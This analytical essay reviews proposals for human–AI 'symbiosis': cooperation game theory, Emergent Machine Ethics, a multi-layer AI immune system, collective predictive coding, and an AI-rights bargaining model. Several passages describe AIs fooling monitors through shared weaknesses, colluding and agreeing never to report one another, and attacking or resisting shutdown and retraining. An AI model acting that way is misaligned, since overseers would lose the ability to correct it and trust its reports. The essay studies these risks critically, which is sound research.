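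Threats would work by reducing what the AI gains after a breakdown. Yamakawa's list of research topics includes switches that would trigger worldwide electromagnetic pulses, which destroy electronics, and deceiving a superintelligence about how many kill switches humanity has. Hayashi has suggested "cognitive warfare", in which people would influence the beliefs of groups of AIs much as election campaigns influence voters. Yamakawa warns that aggressive measures could destroy trust between humanity and superintelligence. A partnership that depends on such measures resembles an armed truce, and they would also give an AI a reason to disarm people first.

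The AI's own values can change the result more reliably. Suppose it can earn 4 alone, but it also cares about people, and their faring well is worth 1.5 a round to it. Cooperation now brings 4.5, and the threshold is

(5 − 4.5)/(5 − 4) = 0.5

which is what it was when the AI depended heavily on people. Exchange alone cannot secure harmony with an AI that has outgrown its need for humans. Somebody must also have succeeded in giving it some concern for them, which is a problem of value alignment.

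### The ecosystem scenario

The game has only one AI, but there may be many. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023), an English translation of a 2018 paper, describes four possible futures that differ in whether any AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage". Takahashi defines this as having an effective answer to every move by its opponents.

- **Singleton:** one superintelligence gains this advantage.
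- **Multipolar:** one could gain it, but treaties or competition prevent this, at least for a time.
- **Ecosystem:** AI reaches its limits before any system can gain the advantage, and many AIs depend on one another.
- **Upper bound:** AI designed by humans never becomes able to act without human instructions.

The ecosystem scenario goes back to Yamakawa's 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute. Takahashi asked what could keep one AI from dominating the others. To dominate, an AI would have to predict what its rivals will do. For many predictions, the computing needed grows exponentially with the number of things to predict. If each extra factor doubles the work, an AI with twice its rival's computing power can take only one more factor into account. Signals also cannot travel faster than light, so an AI spread across the planet reacts more slowly than one in a single building.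 And to improve its hardware, an AI may have to wait for physical experiments, however fast it thinks.

These limits make a singleton less likely but do not rule it out. Takahashi points out that an AI might gain a temporary lead by luck and use it to make the lead permanent before the others catch up. He wanted to identify what the outcome depends on, and did not claim that the ecosystem would emerge.

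Inoue is more optimistic. She compares the ecosystem to Aristotle's government by the many, and argues that instrumental convergence would help keep it stable. Each superintelligence would have reason to prevent the network from collapsing, because a collapse would threaten its own goals. She considers this balance "theoretically robust" and the scenario probably the most desirable of the three she examines, which exclude the upper bound. But she also writes that the balance could fail if agents put quick gains ahead of long-term stability, use up resources that nobody manages, or pass errors on to one another until much of the network breaks down.

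In terms of the game, Inoue's argument is that an AI outside the network would earn very little. That gives it a good reason to cooperate with whatever the network depends on, but the network may not depend on people. Horses were once essential to transport in large cities, and they now have almost no part in it, even though transport has become more interdependent. Similarly, AIs could depend closely on one another for electricity, chips and information after they stopped needing humans for any of these.

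Takahashi's scenario even weakens the human position in one respect. He compares the ecosystem to the internet and the power grid, which people cannot shut down because so much of what they do relies on them. People would depend on AI in the same way, so a breakdown would harm them more, and they would find it harder to punish an AI by refusing to cooperate.

Having many AIs could still protect people if some of the AIs valued people. An AI that wanted to exploit humans would then risk losing the cooperation of other AIs, whose help it might need long after it had stopped needing human help. The "eight million gods" that the manifesto's supporters hope for would be safer than a single god only if some of them cared about people and were strong enough to restrain the others.

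## Technical proposals for bringing harmony about

Yamakawa and his colleagues propose making AIs care about people and having them police one another. They would copy the brain's layout so that an AI develops human-like values, and encourage AIs to form ethical norms together with people. Researchers at Kyoto University, ALIGN and elsewhere have added a theory of how groups come to share the meaning of words, which they hope to extend to beliefs and values. Parts of these proposals exist as software, small experiments and a prize competition, but the rest has not been put into practice.

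### Brain-like AGI

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative originally planned to combine machine-learning programs, each doing one kind of job, using neuroscientists' maps of how brain regions connect. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Yamakawa said that such a map could serve as a design diagram for linking hundreds of programs. Engineers would choose a program for each region, connect the programs as the brain connects its regions, and let the whole system learn. He already had candidates for some regions: image-recognition networks for the visual areas, reinforcement learning for the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help it learn from reward), and a simple kind of neural network for the cerebellum. He estimated, "for argument's sake", that the work was one-third complete.

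People get their values from what their brains find rewarding, what they notice in others and how they were brought up, rather than from a list of rules. A machine with parts and wiring similar to the brain's might learn similar values from the same experiences, so its developers would not have to describe every value in advance.

Yamakawa thought an AI would need more than the right wiring. His laboratory at Dwango also studied "intuitive physics", the rough understanding of objects and movement that a child develops from birth, because he thought an AI that acquired knowledge differently from a child would not grow up like a human. The same reasoning applies to values, which makes the plan harder. Even if its modules are connected faithfully, a machine that has never been hungry, had parents or lost a friend lacks much of what forms a human conscience.

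People also have different values despite sharing a brain architecture. A torturer's brain has much the same layout as his victim's. The layout specifies which parts exchange signals but not what the system will find rewarding, so engineers could connect every region correctly and still build a machine that enjoys the wrong things. Making a machine human-like would also bring danger, because humans can be ambitious and resentful, and few people would trust any human with the power that a superintelligence might have.

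By 2017 the Initiative had Life in Silico, a simulated environment for training and testing AI, and BriCA, a platform for connecting machine-learning modules. It was also working on a design based on the brain's wiring and on ways to evaluate AGI. These tools are useful for building AI, but they provide no evidence about the values of the resulting systems.

In 2024 Yamakawa proposed a new role for brain-like AGI, as a bridge between humans and superintelligence. He no longer assumed that the first AGI would be brain-like. Instead, his group would publish a design for human-brain-like AGI as early as possible, so that people could convert the first AGIs to it, whoever had built them. Besides interpreting between humans and superintelligence, a converted AGI would carry on human culture, helped by human-like values and perhaps a simulated body.

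People who don't speak the other language need an interpreter most, but they are also the least able to tell when it is lying. Comparing the AGI's internal states with brain activity would help detect lies only if the signals inside its modules resembled the brain's. Two modules connected in the same way might learn to represent pain, or a promise, quite differently. Converting the first AGI into a brain-like version would also require its owner's consent, and the owner would have a reason to refuse if that version were slower or less profitable.

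### Emergent Machine Ethics

On 4 December 2025 Yamakawa, Rafal Rzepka, Taichiro Endo and Ryutaro Ichise posted *Emergent Machine Ethics* on LessWrong. They call the norms that humans and AIs would form together "co-creative ethics". Their research programme has three parts, described below in the order in which they would affect an AI.

Human Co-creation Groundwork supplies the starting values. Developers would use imitation learning, in which an AI copies human examples, along with inverse reinforcement learning and extensions of Constitutional AI. They would train the AI to hold the values, explain the reasons for them to it, and gradually allow it more autonomy.

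The AI would then deal with people and other AIs, and norms would form among them. Ethics Emergence Dynamics is the study of which norms these would be. It uses game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many learning programs share an environment and adapt to one another. Yamakawa and colleagues want to know under what conditions the norms favour symbiosis, and they consider limits on computing power and communication potentially helpful. For example, an agent that cannot finish a large job with its own computers has a reason to stay on good terms with its neighbours.

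The remaining part, the Inter-Intelligence Evaluation System, is a platform on which humans, AIs and combinations of the two would judge one another's conduct. It would pool the judgments, check how reliable each judge is and flag misconduct. One planned use is to support AIs that refuse to help someone make weapons or malicious software. The platform would need a way to identify which judges are independent, since an AI could otherwise run a thousand copies of itself and have each counted as a separate judge.

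At first, people would mainly influence AI. Later, each would influence the other, and AIs would point out inconsistencies in human ethics. An AI might ask, for instance, why a country punishes cruelty to dogs but tolerates much the same treatment of pigs.

Human Co-creation Groundwork could use the same training code as ordinary alignment, but the two would differ in how engineers respond if the AI's values later change. Suppose a hospital's AI is trained to hold that patients must consent to treatment, but after years of dealing with other AIs, it concludes that health matters more than consent. Under ordinary alignment, engineers would treat this as a fault and retrain the system. Under Human Co-creation Groundwork, they might treat it as an occasion for dialogue, because the original values were only meant as a starting point. They would then need a way to tell moral progress from a malfunction,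 which the framework does not yet provide.

The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter acknowledges the risk in *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now*, which describes the groundwork as a way to make acceptable norms more likely, without guaranteeing them or controlling what emerges. People would therefore give up the strongest safeguard in ordinary alignment, the ability to declare the outcome a mistake and correct it.

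The programme is still theoretical. Yamakawa and colleagues' list of future work includes the mathematics of when good norms emerge, a prototype of the evaluation platform and tests in large simulations. The *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* records 23 submitted papers for the workshop, which took place in Singapore on 27 January 2026 alongside a major AI conference. The workshop brought the new approach together with an older one, in which designers write ethical rules in formal logic.

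### When a norm can last

Yamakawa and colleagues want co-creative ethics to be an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term from John Maynard Smith's work on game theory in biology. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, the few who try something else do worse. (The full definition also covers ties.) Such a norm can last even if nobody is virtuous, because anyone who departed from it would be worse off.

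In a population of AI agents that meet in pairs, two cooperators might get 3 points each, while an exploiter gets 5 from a cooperator. Cooperation is then unstable, because the first exploiter in a population of cooperators scores more per meeting than the others. If successful agents are copied more often, exploitation spreads.

Now suppose that other agents watch for exploitation and impose a fine of 4 with probability *q*. The exploiter can expect 5 − 4*q*, and cooperation is stable if this is less than 3:

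5 − 4*q* < 3, so *q* > 0.5

The watchers must catch exploiters more than half the time. Raising the fine to 10 would lower that threshold to one in five. But a fine deters only an agent that has something to lose, and a program that can restart from a hidden copy may have very little.

Mistakes raise the bar. If the watchers also fine innocent cooperators with probability *f*, a cooperator can expect only 3 − 4*f*, and the condition becomes

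*q* − *f* > 0.5

A system that catches 90 per cent of exploiters but also fines 45 per cent of cooperators therefore fails. If each watcher loses 0.2 points a meeting, agents that cooperate but leave the watching to others earn slightly more than those that also watch. The agents that don't watch become more common, *q* falls, and eventually exploitation becomes advantageous again. A lasting norm of cooperation therefore needs a second norm that keeps agents watching.

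The Chapter is more hopeful about digital agents than about living things. It argues that copying information takes an AI almost no resources and that sharing knowledge does not use it up, so it becomes rational for AIs to cooperate and to be content with enough resources. It also argues that AIs have a common interest in a stable society, whatever their goals. The point about knowledge is reasonable, but two AIs cannot run different programs on the same chip at the same moment or use the same electricity, so they would still have resources to fight over.

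This calculation counts points only for the AIs, and a norm that is stable among them can still do serious harm to people. Companies in a price-fixing cartel cooperate, keep their promises to one another and punish any member that lowers its prices, and their customers pay more as a result. AIs could similarly settle on a norm of never reporting one another to humans. Every AI would gain from the others' silence, and an evolutionary analysis that counted only the AIs' points would not reveal the problem.

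### Norms among language models

Researchers have begun to study how norms form in groups of language models. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli used groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two agents chosen at random each picked a name from the same list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it it belonged to a group.

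The groups nevertheless settled on a common name. They also tended to favour particular names even when the individual agents had shown no preference at the start, so testing each agent on its own would not have revealed the bias. A large enough minority that always used a different name could convert the whole group. These results are good evidence that conventions can arise among AIs without a central authority, as Emergent Machine Ethics assumes. But any name was as good as any other and no agent lost anything by agreeing, whereas acting ethically often requires an agent to give something up.

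*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, studied cooperation in which agents give up resources to benefit others. Twelve agents took turns deciding how much to give another agent, which received twice that amount. They had limited information about how the recipient had treated others. After each generation, the more successful half survived, and new agents based their strategies on those of the survivors. The experiment ran for ten generations.

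Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which cooperated more than groups of GPT-4o agents. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, only the Claude groups improved further. Results also varied between runs of the same model. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the ranking is out of date. The variation matters more for Yamakawa's programme, because similar agents under the same rules can end up with different norms, and punishment helps only agents that use it well.

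At the second Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue in July 2025, Yusuke Hayashi described simulations in which language models with opposing opinions talked to each other and tended to neutralise each other's views, according to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's report. This effect might calm a dispute, but it would be less desirable if one of the models had been right.

A much larger and messier case followed in January 2026, when Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched. The Chapter reports that tens of thousands of agents joined within a week, formed communities and developed collective patterns of behaviour. Some of the activity was hostile, including attempts to manipulate reputations and "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. The Chapter takes this as a sign that human moderators cannot keep up. Because Moltbook was not a controlled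 experiment, it is hard to tell what the agents worked out among themselves and what their owners had told them to do. The attempts to manipulate reputations are a bad sign for any plan in which AIs grade one another.

AI agents can also work together very effectively against people's wishes. In July 2026, agents coordinated with one another in an unauthorised cyberattack.

### The AI immune system

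A group of AIs with good norms would still need to deal with members that broke them, and the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter proposes an AI immune system to do this at machine speed. *AI Immune System (AIS)* sets a target of 15 to 30 seconds from detecting a dangerous agent to neutralising it. The Chapter says an error could spread through 50 or more systems in tens of seconds, while people would notice after ten minutes and act after thirty. It cites no incident for these figures, but software can clearly spread a mistake faster than people can respond.

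The design has four layers. Suppose an agent that assesses insurance claims starts to inflate them in league with a car repairer's agent.

1. **Edge Sensors** record what each agent does and what computing resources it uses. One of them notices that the agent's behaviour has become unusual.
2. **Local Guardians** combine such warnings and can act at once, for example by cutting the agent off from the payment system.
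3. **Regional Hubs** handle cases that need wider judgment. Thousands of monitoring computers vote on what to do and should agree within one to three seconds, even if some of them have been compromised.
4. The **Global Nervous Net** collects the patterns found around the world and updates everyone's rules, so that other insurers' sensors will recognise the same trick.

Other tools would work across these layers. One would trace the history of an agent's code, which would help investigators find other agents with the same fault. Another would translate international agreements into programs that flag violations automatically. Responses would escalate with the threat, from talking to the agent, to restricting it, to isolating it, and finally to human judgment. Since a human cannot reach a considered decision in 30 seconds, the machines would presumably have to isolate the most dangerous agents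 before a human reviewed the case.

#### Fooling many monitors

An AI clever enough to behave well whenever someone is watching could defeat a single monitor. The Chapter's answer is to use many monitors and give them more resources than the AIs they watch. It argues that fooling all of them at once becomes exponentially harder as their number grows. If each monitor misses a particular offence with probability 0.2, and their mistakes are independent, five monitors will all miss it with probability

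0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about once in 3,000 times. Independence is doing all the work here. Five copies of the same model would probably make the same mistake, and then five are no better than one. Even with different models, if one offence in twenty exploits a weakness that they all share, they will miss at least 5 per cent of offences however many monitors there are. An immune system therefore needs monitors that different people have built in different ways, which is harder than running more of them. Voting has a limit as well. Protocols designed to survive compromised members usually tolerate fewer than a third of them.

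False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed offences. If 100 of a million agents were dangerous, a sensor that caught 99 per cent of dangerous agents and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones would flag 99 dangerous agents and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. The upper layers would have to clear nearly all of these cases within seconds. Otherwise, like an autoimmune disease attacking healthy tissue, the system would keep shutting down harmless software in hospitals and banks.

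#### Whose body is it?

A biological immune system protects its own body, but it is less clear whom the AI immune system would protect. The Chapter's plan for 2025 to 2035 begins with human control. In 2026 and 2027, AI would detect problems and recommend responses, but people would set the standards and decide what to do. From 2027 to 2032, the system would deal with known threats automatically, and from 2032 to 2035 it would run almost entirely on its own.

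The standards would also change from the middle phase onwards, when the Chapter wants to bring in norms that emerge among AIs and people through Emergent Machine Ethics. The immune system would enforce those norms, and its records would help researchers test the theory behind them. The Chapter also wants the system to stop catastrophic acts that people carry out through AI. If the emergent norms prioritised the stability of AI society, the system might treat an engineer trying to shut down the network as a threat. People would need a way to overrule the system, or at least to appeal, that did not depend on its own judgment of what is healthy.

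In its early form, the immune system is a fairly conventional means of control in which AIs assist and humans are in charge, so someone who rejects symbiosis could still want such a system.

The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter has started with a small piece of the bottom layer. Its Detection Challenge asks participants to find collusion in conversations between AI agents that assess insurance claims. In the first two weeks the agents conspire openly, with proposals such as inflating a claim by 20 per cent and splitting the difference. In the next two they collude through code words or timing. An optional last stage involves cartels that shut out competitors. Participants must also recognise harmless coordination, which the Chapter defines as coordination that benefits everyone, humans included. The launch notice, *AI Immune System*, lists Kentaro Inui of the university MBZUAI and Saginawa's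 company bitgrit among the organisers, and prizes totalling $3,000. The challenge is a sensible first test because it treats cooperation between AIs as a possible crime. It tests only detection, so it will not show whether anyone can stop a real agent within 30 seconds.

Saginawa said at the July 2025 dialogue that Bitgrit already attaches digital credentials to AI models to certify who made them and that nobody has tampered with them. Members of the company's human community also audit the models. The audits have to establish whether the models are safe, because the credentials don't show this.

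### Symbiotic alignment and collective predictive coding

Detecting collusion is easier if everyone agrees on what counts as collusion. *Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) offers a theory of how humans and AIs could reach such shared meanings. It starts from political polarisation, which it attributes partly to algorithms that maximise each user's engagement. It argues that alignment methods such as RLHF are poorly suited to this problem, because the harm arises between people and can occur even if each algorithm gives its user what they want.

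Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and revises its picture of the world when a prediction is wrong. Collective predictive coding extends this to a group. *Atom as an Agent* (2026) gives the example of people who each have a different image of an apple because they see it from different angles. By talking, they come to share the word "apple", which connects their separate views and which each of them can use to predict what they will see. The hypothesis is that a society's language develops this way, as if the whole group were learning to predict the world together.

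#### The mathematics

The group's overall error is called its collective free energy, *F*. In the version that Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, give, it has three parts:

*F* = *R* + *I* + *C*

*R* is the prediction error summed over everyone, and it is large when people's private pictures predict poorly what they see. *I* measures how far each person's private picture is from what the shared word would lead that person to expect. If someone calls a thing an apple but pictures something long and yellow, *I* goes up. *C*, the "collective regularization" term, measures how far the group's belief about which word applies has moved from its starting probabilities. A lower *F* means that the words and private pictures together better account for what everyone sees.

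It is tempting to read *C* as a measure of disagreement, but it can rise as people agree. Suppose two words are equally likely at the start. If the group becomes 90 per cent sure that the first one applies,

*C* = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

and if it becomes certain, *C* rises to about 0.69. Being sure is worth this price if the word improves everyone's predictions by more. If the starting probabilities reflect an established custom, however, *C* penalises people for departing from it. *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science* (2024) applies the theory to scientists and interprets the term as social consensus. Scientists may understand a theory in various ways as long as they stay within that consensus. That describes ordinary science well, but a scientist who is right when everybody else is wrong would start out with a high score for error.

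*Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* adds a collective regularization term to multi-agent reinforcement learning. Agents would seek their own rewards and also reduce the group's free energy, while keeping their autonomy.

#### Agreeing on words without sharing data

People cannot show an AI exactly what they see, and an AI's internal numbers mean little to a person. The researchers therefore use a naming game in which the players exchange only words. One player looks at an object and proposes a name. The listener compares how well the proposed name and its present name fit its own perception *c* of the object, and accepts the new name with probability

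*r* = min(1, *P*(*c* | new name) / *P*(*c* | present name))

If the listener's perception has a probability of 0.3 under the new name and 0.6 under the present one, the listener accepts the new name half the time. If the new name fits at least as well as the present one, the listener always accepts it. This rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method. The players then update their categories and swap roles. Under the model's assumptions, repeated play leads the pair towards the names they would have chosen if they had pooled everything they saw.

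Taniguchi and colleagues tested the game in simulations. In the simpler one, two artificial agents observed 256 objects from four categories, each agent from its own angle and with some noise. The agents began with private categories and no agreed names. In all 16 runs, each with a different random starting point, agents that followed the rule ended up with names that matched the true categories better than those of agents that accepted every proposal. The researchers detected no difference between the rule-following agents and a centralised method that used both agents' information.

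A second simulation used photographs-like images of ten scanned objects, such as an apple, from different camera positions. Over ten runs, the rule again beat accepting everything. Its advantage shows why *C* is misleading by itself:

| Average per method | Follows the rule | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| *I* (private pictures against the shared word) | 21.536 | 22.844 |
| *C* (shared belief against the starting probabilities) | 2.273 | 1.948 |
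| *I* + *C* | 23.809 | 24.792 |

The agents that followed the rule had a higher *C*, but their total was lower because the names fitted their private pictures better. *R* was the same for both methods.

#### People and a computer

*Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* put a person in place of one agent. The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed results from 69, excluding those who were inactive or ignored the instructions. Each person worked with a computer to sort ten circles into up to three categories. The person saw the circles in grey, with their sizes and the angle of a notch, while the computer received only their colour values, so neither could sort them reliably alone. They took turns proposing names over 200 exchanges.

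For some participants the computer followed the acceptance rule. For others it accepted every name the person proposed, or rejected every one. The scores below compare the computer's final names with the true categories (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and with the names that an ideal observer who saw everything would favour (1 is a perfect match):

| The computer | People | Match with true categories | Match with ideal observer |
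|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 26 | 0.609 | 0.765 |
| Always accepts | 20 | 0.469 | 0.717 |
| Always rejects | 23 | 0.404 | 0.468 |

A computer that followed the rule clearly came closer to the ideal observer than one that ignored its partner's proposals. But the differences between the first two rows were not statistically significant, so the experiment did not show that weighing the person's proposals works better than accepting all of them. The human participants' own categories did not differ significantly between the groups either. People's decisions to accept or reject proposals followed the formula fairly closely, which suggests that it describes something people naturally do.

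The always-accepting computer behaves like Ju, the courtier who approved whatever his duke approved, so the comparison with it tests whether harmony through useful difference is better than harmony through deference. If it is, a partner that sometimes resists should outperform one that never does. The resisting partner did better in the simulations, but the experiment with people was too small, or the advantage too slight, to settle the question.

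#### From words to values

All these experiments were about names for things. Taniguchi and colleagues assume that both agents are looking at the same object, and leave out their motives and whether each knows what the other is attending to. Values are harder because there may be no object to check. Two hungry people can agree that the thing on the table is an apple but disagree about who should eat it. They may even agree on how to use the word "fair" and still each take the apple when the other leaves the room. Shared language makes negotiation possible, but also deception, as Hayashi pointed out at the July 2025 dialogue.

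*Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* responds to the fear that harmony means conformity by arguing that a coherent society need not be uniform. It represents "plurality" as a stable distribution of beliefs with several peaks, rather than the single peak of a society that has converged on one opinion. Each peak stands for a worldview that many people hold. These worldviews can last side by side, and the people who hold them can keep negotiating.

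Yet two political camps that hate each other also form a distribution with two peaks, and it may be just as stable. The shape alone cannot distinguish plurality, which is desirable under the theory, from the polarisation the theory was meant to cure. The difference lies in how people in one camp treat those in the other, and whether they can still change their minds. The paper relies on "gardeners", social mechanisms that foster trust, for part of this, and leaves their design to future research.

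In his slides on *kyōsei*, Hamada goes further and suggests that symbiotic alignment should treat disagreement between a person and an AI as a sign of health. Ordinary alignment treats it as an error, and two-way alignment treats it as something to reduce. Drawing on information theory, he argues that some detail is always lost when one party conveys its values to another, so perfect alignment is impossible and designers should plan for the misalignment that remains. He also asks whether people should keep a right to leave, so that living without AI stays a real option. A machine built to minimise collective free energy might have little incentive to preserve that option, since people who leave no longer help to improve its predictions.

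## How one could tell whether the principle is met

A company could claim that almost any popular product was "in harmony with humanity", so the principle can guide people only if they can say what would break it. Texts by Yamakawa's circle and Japan's official principles support seven requirements, although these appear separately and the texts rarely describe a breach.

### Seven requirements

AI must not cause a catastrophe. The manifesto commits its supporters to averting catastrophic risks, and a ban on large-scale harm is one of the few rules that AIs could not renegotiate under NAIA. A breach would be obvious, but too late to prevent the harm, so a useful test needs earlier signs, such as an AI that escapes its test environment or gains access to weapons without permission. Developers would have to look for these signs before releasing a system, and governments would need the power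 to block the release.

Humans and AIs must both benefit. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, Yamakawa proposed a "Mutual Benefit Treaty" in July 2025, an international framework under which humans and AIs would defend each other. An AI service fails on the human side if it leaves its users worse off than similar people who never had it. Whoever deploys the service would have to make that comparison. Nobody knows how to make it for an AI, so for now a company could show only that its users benefit.

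The gains from AI must reach people fairly. Yamakawa wanted the wealth of his ecosystem to reach everyone, and participants in the first Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue discussed transparent governance that would stop a few people from gathering all the power. If AI raises a town's average income by 10 per cent but a third of its households lose their work and get nothing, the principle is not met there. Engineers cannot fix this, so governments would have to act through taxes or something like a basic income. They would also have to decide how much inequality is too much.

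People must be able to disagree, both with the AI and with one another about it. Yan Ying's account of the good minister and article 17 of the Seventeen-Article Constitution both support this. Suppose an AI decides who gets a disability benefit, and the appeals office receives 10,000 complaints and upholds none. That breaches the principle unless every complaint was mistaken. To meet the principle, the agency would have to give some of its staff the time and authority to reverse the AI's decisions.

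People must also be able to correct the AI by stopping, repairing or retraining it. Controllability was a principle in the government's 2017 draft guidelines, and NAIA might use kill switches. A breach occurs if an authorised order to stop the AI fails, or if stopping it would do so much damage that nobody dares to give the order. Developers and operators are responsible for preventing both.

Freedom to live without AI has the least support. The Social Principles reject excessive dependence on AI, and Hamada raises a right to leave as a question. A society would violate this freedom if someone who refuses AI could no longer open a bank account or see a doctor. Banks and hospitals would have to keep offering services that don't require AI. Since running two systems costs more than running one, governments would probably have to require this.

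The seventh requirement is that the AI have some standing. In his 2024 paper for the Niigata symposium, Yamakawa wrote that humanity should recognise superintelligence as a bearer of rights (権利主体). It would be a breach if an AI had interests of its own but could take a grievance only to its owner. Legislatures and courts would have to provide the remedy.

### Hamada's five features

Hamada's slides of April 2026 come closest to a specification. He contrasts three questions that designers might start from: how to control AI, how to match its values to people's, and whether the relationship extends autonomy. The last is the question for what he calls symbiotic alignment, which has five features:

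1. It is a process. Alignment is never finished, and people and AI renegotiate their relationship each time they deal with each other.
2. Both sides change. AI also changes people, and how it changes them is open to negotiation.
3. Autonomy needs gradual adjustment, with Illich's two watersheds as the guide to how much to rely on AI.
4. The relationship includes conflict. Designers should treat disagreement, friction and refusal as signs of health.
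5. People may have a right to leave, though Hamada puts a question mark after this one.

He notes beside the fourth feature that complete harmony is not convivial. Taken literally, this means that an AI in perfect harmony with humanity would be flawed.

Counting how often people disagree with an AI is not enough to show whether they still check its recommendations. If doctors reject 5 per cent of a diagnostic program's recommendations, they may be alert, stubborn or working with a bad program. If they reject none, the program may be excellent or they may have stopped checking. A hospital could find out by planting 20 wrong recommendations among the real ones, with a safeguard to catch them before they reached a patient. If the doctors rejected 18 of the 20, they would clearly still be paying attention, and their acceptance of the other recommendations would be more reassuring than if they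 had rejected only two. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

The right to leave is harder to specify because people must be able to exercise it in practice. If a city closed its last map shop and took down its street signs because everyone had a navigation app, anyone who deleted the app would get lost, even though they were free to delete it.

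### Where the requirements conflict

Correcting an AI's values conflicts with the sovereignty that Yamakawa wants humans and superintelligence to recognise in each other. An AI is not sovereign if engineers may rewrite its values whenever they dislike them, but if they may not, they cannot repair a mistake in those values.

A reasonable compromise for stopping an AI is to let operators pause it at once and have the decision reviewed afterwards, much as police can arrest a suspect before a judge reviews the arrest. The operators could keep a complete copy of the AI and restart it if the reviewer found the pause was wrong. Retraining is more difficult because it changes the AI that would complain, and the new version might be happy with what happened to the old one. Yamakawa's one-page 2024 paper gives no rule for such cases.

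Being able to leave conflicts with being dependent, and a party that could leave without losing anything is hardly in *kyōsei* as Yamakawa means it. The conflict is milder for individuals than for whole societies. A person can live without a car even in a country that needs lorries to deliver its food. For a country to be able to give up AI, it would have to keep people who could run its hospitals and power grid without it, and pay them to practise skills it hoped never to need.

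The word "humanity" causes another problem, because people disagree about what they want from AI. Some would welcome an AI companion for a lonely parent, and others find the idea degrading. An AI can satisfy both groups if each family decides for itself, but some decisions, such as whether AI should run the power grid, apply to everyone. Not everyone can get their way on those decisions, so harmony with humanity can mean at most that the people who lose had a fair hearing and can reopen the question later.

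Harmony can also become a reason to silence the losers. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, the organisers of the first Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue wanted people who doubted the manifesto to be able to "sign with confidence". Such organisers may listen to criticism, but they may also treat every objection as a misunderstanding. The usual reply is that harmony is not sameness, as Yan Ying told his duke. That is right about the word's meaning, but it does little to protect a dissenter from a manager who uses the word to mean quiet. Evidence that objections change things, such as a revision to the manifesto that one of its critics had asked for, would be better protection.

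When two requirements conflict, it seems sensible to protect first whatever people could not restore later. For example, a country that can still correct its AI can later fix an unfair distribution of wealth, but distributing wealth fairly would not restore a lost ability to correct its AI. By the same reasoning, if nobody knows whether an AI has interests, its owner should store it instead of deleting it.

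### Legal rights as a safety measure

Yamakawa's moral case for AI standing depends on whether AI might feel something like pain. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that some AIs should have rights, whether or not they feel anything like pain, because this would make people safer. Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong.

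They consider an AI that has somewhat different goals from its owner's, can plan, and is strong enough to have a chance in a fight. Under present law it is property. Its owner has every reason to replace it with a more obedient system, and the AI has every reason to resist. "Attack" in their model includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, as well as anything the AI does to disempower people. The AI's payoff comes first in each pair:

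| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

One obvious remedy, a law against switching an AI off or changing its goals without good reason, would still let owners make it work for them all day. In the model, an AI that obeys such an owner might get 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 from a war, so it obeys.

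But this peace is fragile. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, so there is only 3,999 to divide when the AI obeys. The AI needs more than 1,000 to be better off obeying, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, so no division gives both sides enough. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans give something up for everything it gains under such a law.

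Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, all of which corporations already have. An AI could then trade a cancer treatment for computing time. Both sides gain from each trade, and a long series of trades can be worth more than winning a war. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would not be enforceable, because the victims of a breach would not be around to sue. The same problem affects Yamakawa's Mutual Benefit Treaty, which would need many smaller exchanges to give both sides a reason to keep it.

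Even with these rights, war remains possible in the model, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think the law would help by showing the AI that people intend to cooperate.

They would not give AI every human right. A right to reproduce could let it quickly outnumber people, a right to improve itself could upset the balance of power, and a right to privacy could let it do either in secret. Zeng, Lu and Sun's symbiosis principles, by contrast, give an AGI some privacy.

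#### Objections

Rights could make AI more dangerous by letting it get rich and buy weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein answer that the rights should come with duties. The law could forbid an AI from buying weapons or from improving itself without human oversight, and require it to record what it uses its computers for. Courts could fine an AI that broke these rules or ban it from a line of business, as they can stop a dishonest lawyer from practising. Such penalties would not deter an AI that owned nothing and expected to be deleted anyway.

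They also argue that an AI of this strength would fight if it had no rights, so at worst the rights would delay a war. This argument depends heavily on their choice of game, and they acknowledge that relations between humans and AI might not start as a prisoner's dilemma. If peace were already stable without rights, giving AI property would add a new danger while doing little to reduce existing ones.

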